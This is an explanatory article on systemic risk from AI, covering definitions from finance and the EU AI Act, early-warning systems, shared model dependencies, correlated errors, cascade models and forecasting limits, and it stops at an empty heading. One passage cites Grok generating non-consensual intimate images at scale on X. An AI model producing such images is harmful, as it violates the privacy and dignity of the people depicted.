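# Early warning and prevention of systemic risk from AI

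## What do systemic risk, early warning and prevention mean in a society that runs on AI?

Systemic risk is the risk that a failure in one part of a connected system spreads until the whole system stops working properly. The term comes from banking, where regulators worry that the collapse of one bank will bring down others and then hurt businesses and households that never dealt with any of them. Lawmakers and researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI) because many organisations rely on the same few AI models. An early-warning system consists of watching for a hazard, judging the signs, telling those who must know, and being ready to respond. Prevention is action that lowers the chance of harm.

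In a hypothetical city, a hospital network, a bank and a power company all use the same general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks and is built into many companies' products. The hospital network uses it to sort incoming patients by urgency, the bank to flag payments that look fraudulent, and the power company to forecast the gap between supply and demand on the grid every fifteen minutes. Each bought its software from a different vendor, and none of them knows that all three vendors rent the model from one developer. The model is a shared dependency, which is a model, supplier or component that many organisations rely on, so that they can fail together. If the developer releases a faulty update, all three organisations have problems on the same day, and each at first assumes that the fault is its own. If the power company's bad forecasts then cause a blackout that stops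 the hospital's computers, the result is a cascade, a chain of failures in which each failure makes others more likely.

### Systemic risk in finance

Financial regulators have used the term "systemic risk" longest, but loosely. *What is systemic risk anyway* (2009), a commentary from the Atlanta Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks, says that the term arose in policy debate rather than economic theory and that people often use it without a precise definition. Some confuse it with *systematic* risk, the part of an investment's risk that an investor cannot remove by spreading money across many assets.

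The financial crisis of 2008 led to a more precise definition of systemic risk. The International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board wrote *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009) for the G20 governments. It defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption to financial services that is caused by damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy, meaning jobs, production and trade. By this definition, a crash in share prices that makes millions of people poorer is not a systemic event unless it also stops the financial system from providing some service, such as credit. A bank failure that barely affects the rest of the economy is not a systemic event either.

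This definition rests on an argument about incentives. Each bank balances its own risk and return, and has little reason to count the damage its failure would do to everybody else. Economists call this damage a negative externality, and it is a standard reason for macroprudential supervision, the oversight of a financial system as a whole rather than of each firm separately. The argument also applies fairly well to the invented city. The power company may test its forecasts carefully, but nobody on its staff is responsible for checking how many hospitals use the same model.

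The IMF, BIS and FSB propose judging which parts of a system matter most by their size, substitutability (whether others could provide the same service after a failure) and interconnectedness. Institutions that are individually small can matter a great deal together if they are in distress at the same time. Importance also changes with conditions, since in a panic the failure of a minor firm can make people doubt all the others. The three bodies therefore warn that a strict division between systemic and non-systemic parts may hide real threats.

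### Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, limits systemic risk to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", according to the definitions reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, often called frontier models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, through the firms that build on the model and on to their customers.

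Whether a model qualifies depends largely on the computing power used to train it, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (ten trillion trillion). The Commission can also designate a model that it judges equivalent in capabilities or impact.

The Act's condition about spreading is close to the financial idea of systemic risk, and one of its explanatory recitals mentions an event that sets off a chain reaction across an entire city. The problem is that the Act ties the risk to the most advanced models. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object that decades of work on finance located systemic risk in the interactions between components, whereas the Act locates it in the properties of a single component.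 They consider several readings of the word "specific" and reluctantly conclude that a risk counts only if it is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in lesser ones. A danger that is equally large in old and new models therefore doesn't count, however large it is. A model may also lose its status when a better one appears, even if just as many hospitals still depend on it.

The Act's computing threshold is clear, spares small firms a heavy burden, and directs enforcement at the most likely sources of trouble. Hacker and colleagues accept most of this defence, but they object that lawmakers wrote a sensible limit on who must comply into the definition of systemic risk, as if nothing below the limit could be systemic.

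Suppose the power company replaces the big model with a small forecasting program, built for this one job with a tiny fraction of the computing power. The program is not a general-purpose model, so the systemic-risk rules do not apply to it. The Act has a separate class of "high-risk" systems, which includes safety components in critical infrastructure. But the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* examples, which accompany draft guidelines, exclude almost exactly this kind of program from that class. In the example, an AI system under human supervision forecasts grid imbalances at fifteen-minute intervals. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead the company and the market, affect grid stability and so disrupt the electricity supply. It still would not class the system as high-risk, because it sees no direct link between the system and the potential harm.

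Systemic risk consists of indirect links, so this is a large omission. The reason for it is that almost any software in a power company has some indirect link to a blackout, and a class that included all of it would be useless. EU lawmakers have moved towards a narrower reading. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, specifies that a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software meant only to improve performance or efficiency does not qualify. The definition still covers components whose failure endangers people or property, which leaves some room to argue that it includes the forecaster. The high-risk rules for infrastructure will not apply until 2 December 2027.

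### The wider meaning, and a catalogue of it

"Systemic risk" from AI can mean different things to different people. Many writers use it for any harm big enough to affect a whole society, whether or not a failure spreads. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, did include a section on single points of failure, which warned that a fault in one widely used model could hit finance, healthcare and other critical sectors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has two sections under systemic risks, one on labour markets and one on human autonomy. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses a different label, "critical system risks", for failure, misjudgement and overreliance in high-risk uses.

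Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic catalogue of systemic risks in the wide sense, *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They began with 1,781 documents, kept 86, and identified 13 categories of risk and 50 sources of risk in them. The categories include loss of control over AI, its use in warfare, discrimination, environmental damage, the concentration of power and harm to animals. The catalogue records what academics have discussed. The researchers did not judge how plausible the risks are, and they describe the catalogue as a first version based on a rapid reading. They also note that finance uses "systemic risk" differently. Connected failure has no category of its own and appears mainly in the list of sources, under entries such as dependency on providers, interconnected networks and "algorithmic monoculture", the dominance of a few models.

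Uuk and colleagues find that systemic risks in the wide sense are usually cumulative, more like climate change than a sudden accident. Suppose the hospital's model ranks patients from one district as slightly less urgent than they are, every day, for years. This is a standing condition: a continuing, widespread harm with no clear start or end. No single incident marks it, so an early warning system that responds only to incidents would miss it. Someone would have to compare outcomes across districts over a long period to find it.

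### Prediction, early warning and prevention

Prediction means estimating what will happen, and early warning means detecting that a harm has begun or is near. A society can have prediction, early warning or prevention without the other two, although public debate about AI often conflates them. Seismologists, for example, cannot predict when an earthquake will strike, but they can place sensors that detect the first shaking and alert places further away before the worst of it arrives. Nobody can prevent the earthquake, but builders can put up houses that stay standing. Such houses provide resilience, which is the ability to limit damage, keep working and recover, whatever the cause of the shock.

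In the invented city, a prediction would be an estimate that a faulty update has a 2% chance of disrupting all three organisations in the coming year. An early warning would be a message at one in the morning that the new version of the model is making strange errors. Prevention might be a rule that the developer test each update on a few customers before sending it to the rest. That rule lowers the chance of disaster even without a prediction or a warning. The hospital's resilience depends on whether its nurses can still sort patients without the software.

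How far people can rely on prediction depends on whether they face risk or uncertainty. The AI Act defines risk in the usual way, as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Economists often follow Frank Knight, who in 1921 used "risk" for cases where people can measure the probability and "uncertainty" for cases where they cannot. Ordinary card fraud is a risk in Knight's sense, because a bank can estimate its probability from millions of past payments. A fault that disrupts a hospital, a bank and a power grid together through a shared model is much closer to uncertainty. There is no long record of such events, and the *International AI Safety Report* found no reliable method for predicting how failures spread through interconnected systems.

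Some invented figures show why this matters to a finance ministry. Suppose the triple failure would cost €500 million, and a backup system costing €4 million a year would halve its chance. If the chance is 2% a year, the expected loss is €10 million a year. The backup saves €5 million of that, so the ministry should pay for it. But if experts will only commit to a range from 0.1% to 10%, the backup saves between €250,000 and €25 million a year, which could be far less or far more than it costs. The ministry can't settle the choice with more arithmetic, so it has to learn more about the hazard or choose a policy that does tolerably well across the range.

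### The four parts of an early-warning system

Disaster agencies learned long ago that a warning is of little use without a wider system to support it. *Early warning system*, the definition used by the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), lists four parts: knowledge of the risk, monitoring and forecasting, communication, and preparedness to respond. The whole system can fail if one part fails or the parts do not work together.

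Knowledge of the risk covers both the hazard and who is exposed to it. For a flood, an agency needs maps of the river and of the houses beside it. For AI, a government would need to know what the leading models can do, partly through capability evaluations, which test a model's abilities, especially those that could cause serious harm. To know who is exposed, it would also need a register of which essential services depend on which model, through which vendors, and what each service could fall back on. In the invented city, that register would have shown the shared dependency before anything went wrong. The bank could not have drawn it up alone, because it knows only its own vendor.

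Developers see error rates and outages across all their customers, while a hospital sees how the errors affect patients. To monitor AI, a government would need regular, comparable reports from both, and staff with enough technical skill to distinguish a temporary problem from a flaw in the model. It would probably also need a legal right to the information, because firms have commercial reasons to withhold it.

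The warning then has to reach the right people. UNDRR's standard is that warnings come from an official source and be authoritative, timely, accurate and actionable, with information on likelihood and impact. Telling hospitals to stop using the version released on Tuesday to sort patients and go back to the previous one would meet that standard, but telling them that the model may be unreliable would not. A government would need one office with the authority to send such warnings, and a current list of contacts in hospitals, banks and power companies, which normally answer to different ministries. It would also need a way to warn people privately, since attackers can learn where to look from a public notice about a security flaw.

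Readiness to respond is the easiest part to neglect because it costs money even when nothing goes wrong. The power company needs an older forecasting method that still works and engineers who have practised with it. The developer needs to be able to withdraw an update quickly, and the government needs to decide beforehand who can ask or order the developer to do so. Without these preparations, people could do little with the hours that a perfect alert at one in the morning would give them.

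The same organisation doesn't have to run all four parts. UNDRR's *Early Warnings for All*, a plan for extending disaster warnings, has a different organisation lead each part. Some split seems hard to avoid for AI too, because developers know the models, users know their own weak points and each regulator knows its own sector. If the work is split, coordinating it becomes a separate task.

### Lead time, false alarms and indicators

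Lead time is the time between a usable warning and the harm it warns of. It has to be longer than the time people need to check the warning, pass it on and act. If the power company needs forty minutes to switch to its old forecasts and the hospital needs six hours to call in extra nurses, a two-hour warning gives only the power company enough time. Lead time shrinks when the software acts by itself. An AI agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions in software or online, can do damage before anybody has read the alert.

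Warning earlier, on weaker signs, produces more false alarms, meaning warnings when no harm would have followed. Even a very good monitor can produce more of them than most people expect. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs on one night in 1,000, and a monitor catches 99% of these faults and goes off by mistake on only 1% of ordinary nights. Over 1,000 nights it will give about one true alarm and ten false ones. Whether that is tolerable depends on what people must do when the alarm sounds. An operator who has got out of bed for several false alarms may well ignore the true one. But if each false alarm only means using the old forecasts for an hour, ten of them are worth accepting to avoid a blackout.

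Early warning and prevention depend on indicators, which are measurements that people watch because they may change before harm occurs. Safety specialists call an indicator *leading* if it changes before the harm and *lagging* if it records harm already done. The share of the city's essential services that run on one model is a leading indicator, as is the number of months since the nurses last practised working without it. Patients harmed and hours without power are lagging indicators. The same figure can be lagging for one organisation and leading for another. A jump in wrongly blocked payments on Tuesday evening is a lagging indicator for the bank, whose customers already cannot pay, but a leading one for a hospital that receives the same update at midnight, provided somebody tells the hospital.

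A trigger is a preset level of an indicator at which a stated action must follow. For example, a power company might have to return to the previous version of its AI system if errors on a set of test cases exceed 2% for an hour. Setting the level in advance means that staff don't have to debate whether to act while the problem is unfolding. The AI Act's figure of 10^25 operations works somewhat like a trigger, since crossing it creates a legal presumption. But it measures the computation used to build a model, which would be the same whether one hospital or every hospital in Europe depended on that model.

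Events can also serve as indicators. An incident is an event in which AI contributed to harm, and a near miss is one in which it nearly did but human action or luck prevented it. Near misses are useful because they usually outnumber disasters and can expose the same faults with far less harm. However, the AI Act's term "serious incident" covers only events that lead to actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to property, a breach of fundamental rights or a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. If an engineer at the power company overrides an absurd forecast and prevents an outage, no serious incident has occurred under the Act, even though the next company to receive the same forecast may have nobody on duty to question it.

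## How can an AI failure spread from one place to a whole society?

Most software failures stay where they start. If a hospital's triage program crashes, for example, nurses might sort patients by hand for an afternoon, with no effect on the rest of the city. A failure can spread if many organisations depend on the same component, if events move too fast for anyone to step in, if automated systems react to one another, or if people can no longer do the work without the software. The best-documented cases involve older software, so the argument that AI failures could spread in these ways rests partly on inference from them.

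### Shared dependencies

If ten organisations each use an AI system that fails on 1% of days, they will have about 36 failures a year between them on average (10 × 0.01 × 365), whether or not they share a model. But if the systems fail independently, the chance that all ten fail on a given day is 0.01^10, or one in 100 billion billion. If one shared model causes all the failures, all ten fail together on 1% of days, or three or four times a year.

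The shared model also produces fewer bad days. With ten independent systems, each failing on 1% of days, at least one organisation has trouble on 9.6% of days (1 − 0.99^10), or about 35 days a year. A regulator who counted days with a failure would conclude that the shared model was safer, but whether it is depends on whether the organisations can cover for each other. When one of ten hospitals fails, ambulances can go to the other nine, but if all ten fail at once there is nowhere to send the patients, and the harm is likely to be much more than ten times that of a single failure.

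Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formally analysed this problem, known as algorithmic monoculture, in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result as showing that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each user and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. Financial regulators worry about the same externality. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) list monoculture among the effects of wide deployment that nobody can predict by examining a model alone.

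The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 was a failure of a shared dependency, although modern AI did not cause it. CrowdStrike is a US security company whose Falcon program monitors customers' computers for attacks. At 04:09 UTC, it sent Windows users a configuration file that made the program check a 21st input value when the software supplied only 20. The program tried to read memory outside its permitted range, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand, one at a time.

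Microsoft estimated that the file crashed 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. These included computers at airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Parametrix, which insures businesses against cloud outages, estimated $5.4 billion in direct losses for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft.

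It is fairly safe to infer that an AI developer that updates a model for all its customers at once could spread a fault in the same way, because the distribution works alike in both cases. An AI fault could be worse in one respect, because it may go unnoticed for longer. A crashed computer is obvious within minutes, but a model that has started to give slightly worse answers keeps running.

### Errors that different models share

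Buying AI from different suppliers gives less protection against widespread failure if their models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 349 language models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and 71 models' answers to another 14,042. Good models naturally agree on right answers, so the study measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. Among the 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. Among the 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

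Models from the same developer or with the same underlying design had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that models may be growing more alike as they improve. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

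Kim and colleagues simulated a job market using real résumés, in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.3% (0.75^20) of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When the firms used language models, about 20% got none, even with 20 different models in use. Some of those applicants were presumably poor candidates, but a good candidate whom all the models underrate would also be shut out of the whole market, without any firm noticing a fault.

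Nikhil Garg, who helped write the study of correlated errors, and Raghavan, who helped formalise monoculture, have since questioned the measurements. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), they and Nathanael Jo point out that if all models pass easy questions and fail hard ones, they will agree more than their accuracy predicts, even without any hidden connection. When the three estimated each question's difficulty and allowed for it, most of the excess agreement shrank, and some of it turned slightly negative.

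Jo and colleagues' second experiment suggested the opposite. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the excess agreement disappeared, then returned as they added other companies' models. If every model in a sample has the same blind spot, the questions in that blind spot just look difficult. The researchers say they cannot tell which explanation is right for the main dataset.

When ten services fail together, the immediate effect on the people who depend on them is the same whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on why the errors coincide. A second supplier helps if the errors come from shared training or design, but not if the case is hard for every available model.

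How much protection do extra models give? Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had groups of AI models bet on the answers to questions. They then estimated how many independent forecasters each group was worth:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of models and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. Ten copies of one model had a correlation of 0.70, making them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding copies barely helps because the result can never exceed 1/ρ, and in the experiment 40 copies did no better than five. Different model families had a correlation of 0.40, at which ten models would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

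Begin and colleagues traced much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a late stage of training that steers a model towards answers its trainers prefer. In one pair of otherwise matched models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. The study used small open models and questions designed to catch common misconceptions, so the numbers may not carry over to the models that hospitals and banks buy. The formula applies to any group of models whose errors are correlated.

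### Tight coupling

In a shared-dependency failure, the organisations can all fail without affecting each other. In a cascade, one failure leads to the next, and the outcome depends heavily on how much time people have to interrupt it. This is central to *Normal Accidents* (1984), in which the sociologist Charles Perrow explains why some technologies have disasters even when their operators are careful. Perrow singled out complex interactions, in which parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see, and tight coupling, in which each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack and few chances to stop.

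A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a problem such as a timetable error can wait a few days to be fixed. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators thought the valve was shut, misread the water level and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor core melted. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they result from the way the system is built, even if they are rare.

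Perrow also saw a dilemma in running these systems. Staff on the spot need freedom to improvise because the systems are complex, but they also need to follow strict procedures set from the centre because the systems are tightly coupled. An organisation struggles to have both. Extra safety devices do not necessarily help, since each one adds interactions.

Other researchers found this too pessimistic. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which run complex and tightly coupled operations with few serious accidents. They attributed this record to constant training, backup staff and a culture in which junior people can halt the work. Critics also say that complexity and coupling are hard to measure in advance, so people are tempted to diagnose them after an accident.

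The case for AI oversight can rest on Perrow's weaker claim, that speed removes a safeguard, which is hard to dispute. It doesn't need his strongest claim, that accidents in such systems are inevitable. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, applies the weaker claim to AI agents, which can pass a failure along faster than a person can intervene. It adds that an organisation may run many copies of one agent, all with the same flaw. A colleague might catch a clerk's mistake, but a second copy of an agent may well repeat the first copy's mistake. Both points are based on how agents work and are not yet supported by a record of accidents.

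### Feedback between automated systems

The US stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 is the standard example of automated systems driving each other towards an outcome nobody wanted. The trading programs followed fairly simple rules, and modern AI played no part. According to a joint report by staff of the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, at 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set its program to target 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.

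High-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began trading them back and forth with one another. In 14 seconds these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, and the price fell further.

The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9%, before recovering most of the loss within minutes. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from the shares' value shortly before, some at a cent and others at $100,000. An automatic five-second pause in trading stopped the fall in the futures market.

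People still argue about the trigger. The exchange disputed that the fund's order was to blame, and a London-based trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to market manipulation that included deceptive orders on that day. Under either explanation, the loop could form without any component malfunctioning. The fund's program worked as designed, so testing it alone would have found nothing wrong.

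The idea that today's AI agents would form similar loops in other sectors is mostly inference. But a related mechanism has been observed, in which a large platform multiplies the harm from an AI model built into it. Hacker and colleagues cite Grok, which generated intimate images of people without their consent at scale on the social network X. Nothing broke down in that case, and the model's output could reach a vast audience because it was built into X.

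### The loss of skills and manual fallbacks

A failure stops spreading when it reaches an organisation that can carry on without the failed system. During the CrowdStrike outage, staff at some Indian airports wrote boarding passes by hand. But Delta's staff could not match thousands of displaced crew members to flights on paper, and the airline's crew-tracking software took days to catch up.

Manual fallbacks also decay when nobody uses them. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the operators of a reliable machine get little practice but must still handle the hardest cases. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* provides some direct evidence of this effect with AI. It followed experienced doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, they found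 at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop.

That is evidence of fading skill in one task, which is far less serious than a health service that cannot function. But if many hospitals adopt the same tools at about the same time, their staff will lose practice together, and a hospital in trouble will not be able to borrow experienced people from its neighbour.

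### How failures travel through networks

*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (2002), by the sociologist Duncan Watts, presents a mathematical model of how one failure sets off others. Each member of a network changes state once a set fraction of the members directly linked to it have changed. The change can represent a decision, such as adopting a fashion, or a breakdown.

A small example is six hospitals, A to F, on a ring road. Each takes patients from its neighbours when they close, and closes itself once at least 40% of its neighbours have closed. Each has two neighbours, so a single closure (50%) is enough. If A closes, B and F close next, then C and E, and finally D.

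If the city builds three more roads, linking A with D, B with E and C with F, every hospital has three neighbours. When A closes, each of its neighbours loses only one of three, or 33%, and stays open, so the extra roads make the city safer against a single closure. If two hospitals close on the same day, the outcome depends on which two. If A and B close, no other hospital loses more than one neighbour, and the rest stay open. If A and C close, B, D and F each lose two of their three neighbours and close, and E follows. Of the 15 possible pairs, nine cause no further closures and six close every hospital.

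Watts found the same pattern in large random networks. The key is the vulnerable members, those that a single failed neighbour can tip over. Let p_k be the share of members with k neighbours, ρ_k the chance that such a member is vulnerable (not the correlation above), and z the average number of neighbours. A small shock can set off a cascade across the whole network when

Σ k(k − 1) ρ_k p_k > z

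When both sides are divided by z, this condition is similar to requiring a disease's reproduction number to be above one. Each link that carries the failure must lead, on average, to more than one further link through vulnerable members.

Adding links to a network helps failures spread up to a point, beyond which most members become too stable to fail. Just below that point, Watts's networks looked almost perfectly safe. In one set of 1,000 random shocks, nearly all died out immediately, but one spread through the entire network. Nothing had distinguished that shock beforehand, which makes such cascades hard to forecast. Watts chose random networks because they are easy to analyse, and described them as unrealistic for most real systems. The model therefore explains how such a cascade could happen, but not how likely one is in any actual city.

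Real infrastructure also consists of several networks that depend on each other. Power stations need communications for control, and communications need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) uses the example of the blackout that hit much of Italy on 28 September 2003, when failures spread between the power and communications networks. In the paper's model, every node in one network depends on one node in the other. Removing some nodes from the first network disables the nodes that depend on them in the second. This cuts further nodes off from the main body of the second network, which disables more of the first, and so on until the damage stops growing.

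A single random network whose nodes have four links on average keeps a large connected core until it loses about 75% of its nodes. Two such networks that depend on each other are much more fragile, and collapse once one of them loses about 39% of its nodes. The collapse is also abrupt. Just before it, about 31% of the nodes still belong to a working core, but a slightly larger loss leaves practically none.

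Later work narrowed this conclusion. *Are Percolation Transitions always Sharpened by Making Networks Interdependent?* (2011) found that the collapse is gradual in grid-like networks, where nodes link only to those nearby. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) objected in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* that links between networks in Buldyrev's model can only transmit damage, whereas real communications also let a control centre detect an overloaded power line and reduce the load in time. When they simulated the Polish power grid with this benefit included, closer coupling made the grid more robust, except in a badly designed version where losing communications immediately shut down generators.

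The same distinction applies to AI in the invented city. A forecasting model that helps engineers predict problems makes the grid safer, as long as the grid keeps running when the model fails. If the grid can't run without it, the model adds another possible cause of blackouts.

### Experiments with teams of AI agents

Researchers have begun to test how planted errors affect groups of AI agents. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, arranged agents into six kinds of team, including chains, debates and voting panels, and had them answer questions that required facts from several documents. Giving one agent a factual error lowered the team's accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, while giving all the agents the same error lowered it by 16 to 27 points.

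The small drop shows that agents do not automatically amplify each other's mistakes, and that a team can absorb an error that reaches only one member. This protection fails when every member starts from the same false information, which is the shared-dependency problem on a small scale. Teams built on the largest of the three models tested were the most accurate to begin with, but they still lost 21 to 33 points. The tests used question-answering tasks and open models of modest size, so they are better evidence of how errors spread than of how large the effect would be in a bank or a power company.

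Few organisations have yet built systems in which agents could pass failures to one another. Based on consultations with a selection of companies in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues report that firms often had several agents but rarely connected them on purpose. Coding tools were the main exception, since they send parts of a job to several agents at once. Agents could also affect each other indirectly by editing the same documents and calendars. The idea that a failure could cascade through many organisations' agents is therefore still an inference about systems that companies are only starting to build.

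The invented city's disaster is a mixture of the two. Ordinary software has already disabled hospitals, banks and airlines on the same morning, and blackouts have cut off communications. The least certain link is the middle one, in which a bad AI forecast causes a blackout. Grid operators keep reserve power for forecasting errors, and engineers can overrule a forecast that looks absurd. No experiment described here has tested whether they would overrule a plausible but wrong forecast at three in the morning, after years of accurate ones.

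## Why are cascading failures hard to forecast?

Engineers can often forecast how many parts of a system will fail. A power company with thousands of transformers knows roughly how many will burn out next year because it has records of many similar ones, but it knows much less about how far any one failure will spread. The spread depends on how strongly the parts affect each other, on connections that nobody has fully mapped, and on how people react. Large cascades are also rare, so there are few to learn from. However, some scientists believe certain systems show measurable signs of strain before they collapse. They have found such signs in some lakes and climate records, but the evidence from financial markets, which resemble connected AI systems more closely, is much weaker.

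### Small errors in a growing chain

Let R be the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes, much like a disease's reproduction number. One failure causes R more on average, those cause R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the original failure, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

If each failure causes R further failures on average, the expected total, counting the first, is 1 + R + R² + and so on. This sum is 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9 and 100 when R is 0.99. A forecaster who estimates R at 0.9 when it is really 0.99 is off by only 9%, but predicts a tenth of the correct total. When R is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and a cascade can continue until nothing is left that can fail.

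Estimating R, the average number of further failures that each failure causes, takes a lot of data. Suppose a regulator has records of 100 failures, which caused an average of 0.9 further failures each. If the counts vary as independent random events do (a Poisson distribution), the margin of error is about 0.19 either way. The true R could then be anywhere from 0.71 to 1.09, and the expected total number of failures in a cascade could be anywhere from about three to unlimited. Reducing the margin to 0.02 would take about 9,000 recorded failures. Even if the regulator knew R exactly, it could not predict the size of the next cascade with much precision. When R is 0.9, 41% of failures cause no others, but the standard deviation of the total is 30, three times the average.

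Forecasting is easier when R, the average number of further failures that each failure causes, is low. *Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data* (2017) used a power grid's records to calculate that each line outage led to 0.28 more on average. If that estimate were off by 0.05 in either direction, the expected total per initial outage would still be between 1.3 and 1.5. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) argues that engineers can estimate such averages from a fairly small set of past cascades and then use them to predict the total number of outages.

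When R is closer to 1, researchers can disagree about how far it is from the threshold. In financial markets, the equivalent of R is the average number of market events, such as price changes, that each event sets off. *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012) put it at 0.7 to 0.8 for US markets after 2007, which implies that one outside event leads to a total of three to five events. In *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (2014), Hardiman and Bouchaud estimated it at 1, where the total has no limit. They cautioned that this holds only if their model describes markets exactly, and thought real markets were probably more complicated. Since estimates differ this much even with millions of recorded trades, a precise R for organisations that share AI models is unlikely.

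### Rare losses that dominate the average

Averages are a less reliable guide to losses from cascades than to quantities such as human height, because the losses vary far more. They are often heavy-tailed, meaning that very large losses are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Blackout sizes, for example, roughly follow a power law, in which the chance of exceeding a given size falls only as a power of that size.

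Suppose the chance that a blackout cuts off more than x thousand homes is 1/x. One blackout in ten then affects more than 10,000 homes, one in 100 more than 100,000, and one in 1,000 more than a million. Blackouts of 1,000 to 10,000 homes add about 2,300 homes to the average blackout size. So do those of 10,000 to 100,000 homes and those of 100,000 to a million, because each group is ten times rarer than the last but ten times larger. A company that has recorded 100 blackouts has a 90% chance of having recorded none above a million homes. Its average then leaves such events out, and its largest recorded blackout is a poor guide to how large one could be.

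Chains of failures can produce this pattern even when the largest events have no unusual cause. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) explains that as R approaches 1 from below, the size above which cascades become very unlikely keeps increasing. Spreading therefore affects the extremes much more than the average. In the power-line records, an R of 0.28 implies that spreading added only 39% to the total number of outages, but the share of events with more than five lines out rose from 0.2% at the start of the events to 2.7% by the end.

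Insurers who estimate software risk from past losses have the same difficulty. In June 2024, their data on faulty security updates would not have included the CrowdStrike outage, which happened the following month.

### Connections that nobody has mapped

Forecasters also need a current map of which parts of a system affect which others. On the hospital ring road, three extra roads stopped a single closure from shutting all six hospitals. A forecaster using the old map would still have predicted that one closure would shut them all.

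Maps of AI systems go out of date faster than maps of roads because a vendor can replace the model behind its product in an afternoon without telling a hospital that uses it. *Looking Forward* (2025), on the reliability of AI agents, notes that errors in one layer of an AI system can go unnoticed in the layers that depend on it. The threshold for a large cascade can also change. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) models failures spreading among financial AI agents built on a common model, and finds that the threshold depends on how firms arrange and connect the agents. An estimate of R may therefore become useless whenever firms rearrange their agents.

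A system's record of recovering from shocks can hide its risk of collapse. *Anticipating Critical Transitions* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) explains that in strongly connected systems, neighbours help a damaged part recover until the strain is so great that everything fails together. People considered Caribbean coral reefs highly resilient because they recovered from repeated hurricanes, but in the 1980s a disease killed the sea urchins that ate the algae, and reefs collapsed across the region. Similarly, a bank that has always switched to a partner's system during outages could overestimate its resilience if both now depend on the same AI model.

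Researchers can look for possible cascades without a complete map of how AI systems interact. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) presents a method for diagramming interactions between AI agents and applies it to scenarios in electricity grids and social welfare. Regulators can use such scenarios to decide what to look for, but a forecast also needs probabilities, which the scenarios don't provide.

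### People who react to forecasts

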